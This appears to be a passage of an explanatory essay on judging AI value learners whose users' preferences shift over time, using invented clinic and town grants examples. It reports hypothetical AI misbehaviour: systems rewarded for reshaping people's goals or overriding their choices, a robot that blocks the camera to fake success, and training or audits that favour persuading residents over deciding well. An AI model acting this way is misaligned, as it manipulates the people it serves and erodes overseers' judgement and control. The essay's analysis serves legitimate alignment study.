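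Suppose 30% of patients preferred speed to conversation before the clinic started using AI, and 70% do now. Without the AI, 45% would now prefer speed, because people have grown used to quick service elsewhere. If the clinic switches the AI off for a month, the share falls only to 65%.

| Today's patients compared with | Apparent effect of the AI |
|---|---|
| Patients before the AI | 70 − 30 = 40 points |
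| The same patients after a month without it | 70 − 65 = 5 points |
| Similar patients who never had it | 70 − 45 = 25 points |

Only the comparison with patients who never had the AI gives the right answer. Giving current users a random recommender has the same flaw as the month without the AI, because years of use have already shaped their tastes.

The most useful data would come from yearly surveys of a hold-out group, or of patients at clinics that adopted the AI late. But people in these groups may hear about one-minute results and start to want them too, and the comparison would then understate the AI's effect on preferences.

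### Removing the incentive to change preferences

Designers might avoid some of these problems by building systems that aren't rewarded for changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call preferences a "delicate" part of the world, because it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. They train an agent only on the effects of its actions that don't come about through changes to the delicate part.

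In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent still uses the short path.

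In the clinic, this would mean scoring the AI by the preferences patients would have had without it, so the designer again needs an estimate of the natural shift. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step. Designers have to add assumptions, work in a simulation or hold preferences fixed at their current values.

Removing the incentive also doesn't stop preferences from changing. In a simulated news service, three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. Tastes still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove.

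An evaluator of an AI built this way may still find that people's earlier and later values conflict. But she has less reason to suspect that the AI shaped the later values to suit itself, which matters if where a preference came from affects how much it should count.

### Adaptive preferences, transformative experience and changing selves

The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that the origin of a preference matters. The title refers to the fable of a fox that decides some grapes are sour because it can't reach them. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if a person comes to want something less because it is out of reach, through a process she doesn't control or notice. Satisfying such a preference is weak evidence that she is well off. If patients stopped wanting conversations because the clinic stopped offering them, the evaluator should give less weight to their rating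 of 8 for the AI.

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning, in which someone tries both options and finds that she prefers one. An adaptive preference is more likely to reverse when the missing option returns. The clinic could therefore offer conversations again to a random half of its patients for a few months. If those patients go back to preferring conversations, the manager should distrust the later values. If they still choose speed, she has some reason to think they learned that they prefer it.

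The main objection is that circumstances shape everybody's preferences. When patients first came to value a conversation after a two-day wait, nobody could offer them a result in a minute, so their earlier values may also have adapted to what was available. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that a person's own appraisal of them should help us tell which ones are. Relying on patients' appraisals respects them more than overruling them does, but the AI may have changed those appraisals too.

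L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that people can't properly imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. She argues that people can't rationally choose whether to have such an experience by working out how good each life would feel to them, but they can by asking whether they want to discover the new life and the person they would become. On this view, the 4 that the earlier patients gave the AI is partly a guess about a life they hadn't lived.

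Critics reply that people can learn from others who have already had the experience. Paul answers that a person can't learn from them what the experience would be like for her. This answer is less persuasive for a clinic manager, who is deciding for thousands of patients and needs to know how they fare on average. But the people who can report on life with the AI have already changed, so they will rate it 8 to 3. Paul's alternative, choosing in order to discover a new way of living, doesn't suit the manager either. A patient may make that choice for herself, but a manager who introduces the AI makes it for everyone.

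Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and advises choosing by a weighted average of their values. Give the earlier values a weight w and the later ones 1 − w. The AI path then scores

4w + 8(1 − w)

Without the AI, nobody ever acquires the later values. If we count only the values people actually hold on each path, the path without the AI scores 6, and the AI path scores higher if w is less than one half. If we count the later values on both paths, the path without the AI scores 6w + 3(1 − w), and the AI path scores higher if w is less than five sevenths, or about 71%.

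The main objection is that the average needs weights and a common scale for different selves, and people can reasonably disagree about both. The average can also reward an AI for lowering people's expectations. If patients came to expect so little that they rated the same service 10 instead of 8, the AI's average would rise although their care had not changed. A manager who uses this method should therefore publish the ratings and the threshold with her verdict, so that people who would choose different weights can work out their own answer.

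## Setting a success standard for AI that learns human values

A clinic manager can publish two sets of ratings and let readers weigh them, but the developer of a value learner, an AI that acts on what it infers people value, has to decide whether the system is fit to use. If people have no true values to check it against, the developer can apply a comparative standard, under which the system succeeds if its decisions are at least as good as those human decision-makers would have made.

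In symbols, the system passes if

Q_v(L) ≥ Q_v(H, d)

where L is the system's decisions, (H, d) is the decisions of a group of humans H at date d, and Q_v is how good decisions are by a set of values v. The standard doesn't specify H, d or v, and each choice can change the verdict.

Suppose a town's grants officers used to decide which tenants got emergency help with the rent. Ten years ago the town gave these decisions to an AI that learns human values, and the officers now only check the AI's decisions. The scores below are invented and out of ten.

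| Who decides | By residents' values ten years ago | By residents' values today |
|---|---|---|
| The value learner | 6 | 8 |
| Grants officers ten years ago | 7 | 6 |
| Grants officers today, without the system | 5 | 5 |
| Town councillors ten years ago | 5 | 4 |

The system fails by 6 to 7 when compared with the officers of ten years ago and judged by the values of that time. It passes if the evaluator makes any one of three changes: using councillors instead of officers, today's officers instead of the earlier ones, or today's values instead of the earlier ones.

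The words "would have made" are also ambiguous. They could refer to the withdrawal baseline, in which today's officers get the job back, or to the never-exposed baseline, which is not in the table because nobody can observe it.

### What behaviour can't reveal about values

Those who think people construct their values rather than discover them need a standard of this kind, because they have no hidden right answer to check the system against. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even if such an answer exists, no one can infer it from behaviour alone.

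Suppose an observer knows exactly what a grants officer would do in every possible case. Call this her policy, π. To learn what she wants, the observer has to split π into a reward function R, which scores outcomes by her wishes, and a planner p, which turns wishes into actions and contains all her biases, so that

p(R) = π

Many combinations of wishes and ways of choosing can explain the same behaviour. If someone pays the rent of a family facing eviction, she may want them housed and choose well, want them evicted and choose badly every time, or want nothing and act from habit. Each explanation predicts the same behaviour in every case, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Whatever the system then does for her, its shortfall would be at least half the largest possible under some set of wishes that fits her behaviour.

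Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Reversing both her wishes and her planner takes hardly any extra code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from the opposite. The silly explanations are also among the shortest, because a sensible one has to describe her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

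The claim that sensible explanations are long is a conjecture, and the other results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. But the reversal problem alone is serious, because a system that got the sign wrong would work against the person it was meant to serve.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers must add *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they go wrong. Developers cannot get these assumptions from observing behaviour. People constantly make them about each other, and often agree. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better cards because he seems confident. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could see whether she was calculating the odds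 from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would first need to know what different parts of her brain represented.

Armstrong has since proposed looking for values in people's mental models, which contain small comparisons such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". The procedure would weight one person's comparisons, adjust the weights to reflect what the person wants to want, and combine them into a single scoring function for that person at roughly one point in time. Armstrong regards the result as constructed and accepts that some of the choices are arbitrary. Two careful teams could therefore build different functions for the same person, and neither could prove the other wrong.

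Comparing an AI's decisions with human decisions gives both teams a test that doesn't depend on their own procedures. Each team still needs values to rate the decisions by, but it can use the other team's. Steiner expects an AI that reasoned like people, only somewhat better, to cope fairly well. He thinks it would avoid obviously bad outcomes better than people do, though in *Goodhart* he calls this "not a ringing endorsement".

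### Passing without better decisions

The system scored one point below the officers when the town bought it. Today's evaluator, using today's officers and today's values, finds it three points ahead. The officers' score by the earlier values fell from 7 to 5, which turned the system's one-point deficit into a one-point lead. The change in residents' values added two more points. The system's decisions did not contribute to this shift, since they still score 6 by the earlier values.

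A system that learns values while acting on them may even gain by changing the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one that can either leave a person alone or give her a new goal. It is 99% sure that her original goal is what matters, and allows a 1% chance that whatever she ends up wanting is what matters. Say she achieves 50 out of 100 on her original goal if left alone. The system could give her a new goal so easy that she scores 100 on it, while her score on the original slips to 49.8. The expected score from changing her is

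0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 = 50.3

which is higher than 50, so the system changes her.

If she pursues her original goal imperfectly, as everyone does, the system can raise her score on that goal without the 1%, by overriding her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They admit that their mathematics doesn't yet account for mental integrity or self-determination. The comparative standard as stated doesn't account for them either, because it scores only the decisions.

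### Training on the standard and auditing with it

Suppose the developer trains the system on its lead over today's officers, as today's residents rate it:

reward = Q_v(L) − Q_v(H, today)

The reward rises if the system decides better, if the officers decide worse, or if the residents become easier to please. Training strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward, so the system can learn to wear down officers or win over residents without any plan to do so. Steiner recalls an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked the same to the people training it.

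The developer could fix the officers' score at 7. This would remove the reward for making them worse, but the AI would still be rewarded for pleasing the residents. To prevent that, the developer would have to fix the values too, or use a method like that of Farquhar and colleagues, which doesn't reward effects that occur through changes in preferences.

An auditor who applies the standard once, after training, creates no such incentive. She may still misread the result, because the officers may have lost skill from having less to do. She can fix this by using a better comparison, but the developer has to change what the system learns to do.

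Audits can turn into a slow form of training. Suppose the town tests two versions of the AI each year and keeps the one with the higher score. If one version makes decisions that are a point better, and the other makes the same decisions as before but persuades residents to rate them two points higher, the town keeps the persuasive one. After several rounds, it has selected for persuasion. Hiding the scores from the developer doesn't prevent this, because the town chooses which version to keep.

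### Losing the skill of moral judgement

Doctors who have become worse at finding tumours can still recognise a missed one when the patient falls ill, but grants officers who have become worse at moral decisions may also be worse at recognising a bad one. Making a moral decision and judging it take the same skill, so losing that skill can both lower the human score and raise the system's.

Green's *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of practice. Green takes the idea from a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor on automated weapons, new media and social robots. Vallor thought that technology could also build moral skill, but that market and cultural forces weren't encouraging this. An officer who meets tenants face to face may learn to notice when someone is too ashamed to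 mention a debt, but after ten years of checking decisions on a screen, she may no longer ask about debts. Charles Ess, who writes on digital ethics, fears that AI is removing the opportunities people need to acquire virtues in the first place, which would be a moral form of never-skilling.

Most of this is argument, with little measurement. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. Experiments do show that people take moral advice from AI without much scrutiny. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants said they trusted human advisers more, but advice from a language model influenced them just as much. A model that had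 earlier given them inappropriate, rambling advice was as persuasive as one that had advised them well. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation, although absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

The results from Landes and colleagues suggest that people often skip the reasoning when a model gives them an answer. The study didn't test whether anyone's judgement got worse, but if Green is right about practice, people who skipped the reasoning for years would lose the skill.

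*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises a concern about a narrow skill that people always delegate first. The paper offers no sure remedy, because a system that frees people to use their judgement elsewhere often deserves priority. It expresses the hope that people who reflect on their own abilities will gain judgement and virtue even as they lose technical skills. This could happen to officers if the system does their paperwork, but it is less likely if their town delegates the moral decision to the system and leaves them the paperwork.

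A population can also become less moral without any individual changing. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat. With illustrative payoffs, two cooperators earn 3 each and two cheaters earn 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Some people are selfish and always cheat if they can. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate but cheat if they expect to be cheated. Nobody can see another person's type. At these payoffs, conditional cooperators cooperate with strangers only if they make up at least half the population, so if they make up 40%, everyone cheats.

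Ao and Wu then give people the choice of acting through a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and let everyone see who is using it, so conditional cooperators know when they can safely cooperate. In the model's solution for these payoffs, conditional cooperators use the moral AI about 70% of the time, and both types earn more than before. But selfish people exploit its users and earn 2.12 on average, compared with 1.31 for conditional cooperators. Because the more successful type spreads, the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% towards 17%, where nobody uses the moral AI.

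Removing the AI wouldn't reveal this loss, because without it everyone cheats at 17% just as they did at 40%. The loss would matter if conditions later improved, for example if a new law made it worthwhile to trust strangers once 30% of them could be trusted. The original population would then start cooperating, but the later one wouldn't. This result is purely theoretical, and Ao and Wu show that the decline needn't happen if people can refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't adopted the moral AI. Still, in this model, an AI that never does anything wrong leaves behind a worse group of humans to compare it with.

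### Fixed dates and imagined histories

The simplest fix is to use a date before the system arrived for all three choices. The town would compare the system with the officers of ten years ago, using the residents' values at that time. The system would fail by 6 to 7, however much anyone had changed since.

Besides the usual drawbacks of a fixed standard, this makes the moral mistakes of the chosen date permanent. If a town had fixed its values when officers turned away unmarried mothers, a system that treated those mothers fairly would score lower for it. Armstrong's synthesis has the same limit. The values it builds from a bigoted person are bigoted, and Armstrong isn't sure how to leave room for the moral growth that many people consider part of who they are. A town could use the old values to trigger a review rather than to decide the outcome. A system that scored below the old officers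 would then stay in use only if the council explained publicly why the old values were wrong.

An evaluator could instead estimate how officers and residents would have developed without the system. Since nobody knows, she would consider several plausible histories. Perhaps the officers' decisions would score 6 today after budget cuts, 7 if little had changed and 8 after better training. A system that scores 7.5 beats them in two of the three histories. If it must win in all of them, the result depends only on the most optimistic one. If it must win in most of them, whoever chooses the histories can help it pass by adding another with budget cuts.

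The range also widens with time. If unaided standards drift at random by about half a point a year, the typical drift after t years is 0.5 × √t points, or half a point after one year and two points after 16. On a ten-point scale, a two-point drift leaves few systems clearly better or worse than the humans. Imagined histories are therefore most useful in the first few years, as are forecasts from a clinic's old records.

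### Conditions on how people's values changed

Nora Ammann, who has written about value change as a problem in AI safety, accepts that values change anyway and asks whether a particular change was legitimate. Someone who comes to love classical music by working to understand it has changed legitimately, but a cult member whose leaders have cut her off from her friends has not. On this approach, today's residents can judge the system by today's values if they were able to see what was influencing them and to steer or resist it. Unlike the fixed date, this allows moral progress.

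But an evaluator can easily mistake one kind of change for the other. She might accept any change that followed a conversation full of good reasons. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, giving good reasons had no more effect than giving none, so finding good reasons in a transcript doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. A slow change could also satisfy the conditions at every step, with residents agreeing each year to a little more speed and a little less explanation. By the time residents have to say whether they agreed freely, they have already changed. The evaluator can at least check conditions that leave a record, such as whether the system disclosed its attempts to persuade and whether residents could get advice elsewhere.

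Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) goes further and replaces people's current approval with what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act where those wishes agree. Under this standard, a resident who likes the system only because she doesn't know whom it turns away would not count as approving.

However, the extrapolation has to start from somebody, and if it starts from today's residents, the system may already have influenced what kind of people they wish they were. Armstrong also warns that people's values may simply drift if they reflect for a very long time. The starting point wouldn't matter if extrapolating from the earlier residents and from today's led to the same wishes, but nobody can carry out either extrapolation. Yudkowsky's proposal is more useful as a goal for a value learner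 than as a test of whether it has succeeded.

### Floors and the norms of a role

Some requirements don't need a comparison with human judgement. The town could insist that no family with children loses its home for lack of a grant, and that nobody is refused without a hearing. The system would fail if it broke either rule, even if the officers would have done worse and the residents didn't mind.

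Floors rule out only the worst decisions, so a system could meet every one of them and still be much worse than the officers used to be. A floor's meaning can also weaken while its wording stays the same. A "hearing" that once meant half an hour with an officer might come to mean thirty seconds with a chatbot. An evaluator can protect the rule about evictions by counting them, but protecting the rule about hearings requires a written description of what happens at a hearing.

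In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumptions that people behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences and that rationality means maximising expected utility. They propose that AI systems should follow norms, rather than preferences, and that these norms should suit the system's social role and be ones the people affected could agree on. The town would then judge the system as it would judge a grants officer, who should apply the rules evenly, listen to the applicant and give reasons for a refusal. A system that never gave reasons would fail even if residents loved it.

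These norms hold up better than approval ratings, because people can want a favour and still know that an officer shouldn't grant it. But norms change too, just as the legal standard of care for doctors may change with what machines can do. Tenants who have stopped expecting officers to give reasons may agree to norms that don't require reasons. The old norms also don't cover things no human officer could do, such as chatting with every tenant in town every evening. The town will need new norms for that, and it should write them before most residents have got used to the conversations.

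### Scoring people's ability to overrule

Each of these repairs is a way to find better judges of the system's decisions. Another possibility is to treat people's ability to judge and overrule the system as an outcome that matters in its own right. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation, and that dependence weakens as AI takes over the work. Every step could meet the comparative standard, because each new decision might be at least as good as the one it replaced. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people who hand enough decisions to highly capable AI may become less able to make their own.

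The town could test its officers by planting ten bad decisions among the system's real ones. If they notice eight and get six reversed, the score is 60%. Recording both numbers helps find the cause of a decline. If the officers notice only four, they have lost skill or attention. If they notice eight but get only two reversed, the town has taken away their power.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests deliberately giving people some tasks that an efficient system would do itself. Otherwise, people may lose the ability to judge the results of the tasks they delegate. It also suggests that experts write down their reasons, or list in advance how a decision might fail. In the invented town, if officers decide a tenth of the cases and score 5 where the system scores 6, the average falls only from 6 to 5.9.

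Some tenants get a worse decision so that the officers stay in practice. Officers with the power to overrule will also sometimes reverse a good decision. Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning implies that a system that served these tenants best would leave the officers out. The reason for keeping them has to be that the system may have faults nobody has found. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that would lose four points and that practised officers would catch, their practice saves 0.2 points on average, twice the 0.1 points it loses. The 5% is a guess, but a town that puts it at zero assumes that its value learner has already succeeded.

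A more serious weakness is that people can remain able to overrule a system but no longer want to. Officers who have absorbed the system's values will find little to object to. Planting errors doesn't help much here, because the evaluator needs some set of values to decide what counts as an error. She can plant decisions that are bad by both the officers' earlier values and their later ones, but then she learns nothing about cases where the two disagree. Scoring the ability to overrule therefore protects much better against a decline in the officers' judgement than against a change in their values.

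### Whether a world without AI has any authority

A sceptic may ask why the judgement of people who never had AI should carry special weight. Writing and printing also changed the people who judged them, and nobody now judges books by the values of people who had never read one. According to Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality*, Vallor says that technology has always shaped the moral choices open to people, and that it is incoherent to be both human and against technology. Even the skills that deskilling threatens may not be purely human. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that a doctor who loses a skill to a new machine often exercised it with the help of an older one. On this view, the never-exposed officers have no special status, because other technologies have shaped them too.

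An evaluator can use a comparison with a world without AI to measure what the system caused or to set a standard for good values. The sceptic is right that never having used AI doesn't make anyone wise, but this objection affects only the second use. What the system caused is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Similarly, a historian studying printing's effect on literacy asks what would have happened without printing, without supposing that scribes had better values.

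Using people from that world as judges needs a different defence, which is that the system didn't shape them. We prefer an outside auditor for the same reason, even if the company's own accountants are cleverer. This independence matters more for a value learner than it did for the printing press because, unlike a press, a system trained on approval can adjust what it shows each person until they approve.

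The sceptic can answer that printers also printed what sold, and that churches and kings used the press to persuade. The difference between AI and the press is therefore one of degree, and depends on how many competing systems people use and how closely each adapts to them. A town with several rival value learners would need outside judges less than a town with one. The longer outside judges live without AI, the less they know about life with it, and their opinion of it may become as poorly informed as an illiterate person's opinion of novels. Their judgement should count as evidence, but carry less weight on questions that only experience can answer.

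### If there are moral facts

A moral realist believes that some decisions are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, so for a realist, comparison with humans is unnecessary in principle. If it is wrong to refuse a grant to a family about to lose its home, a system that refuses is wrong, even if every officer at every date would have refused too. Under the comparative standard, a system would pass if it matched people who were badly mistaken. It could also pass because it had persuaded residents to accept a decision that, on the realist's view, is still unjust.

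The realist still has to find out what the moral facts are. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. People usually base that assumption on their own moral intuitions and arguments, and on how much others agree. If AI has influenced all of these, the realist's evidence is contaminated in the same way as everyone else's. Ethics has few fixed points that everyone accepts, so the realist can't easily check this evidence the way a scientist can check a thermometer against boiling water.

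Agreement between people who reached their views separately is some evidence that they are right. Suppose 11 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no moral question, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their majority will be right about 75% of the time. If all 11 instead take their answer from the same AI, which is right 60% of the time, their unanimous vote will look like stronger evidence but will be right only 60% of the time. A realist therefore also has a reason to consult people whose moral views AI hasn't shaped, because their judgements provide independent evidence about the moral facts.
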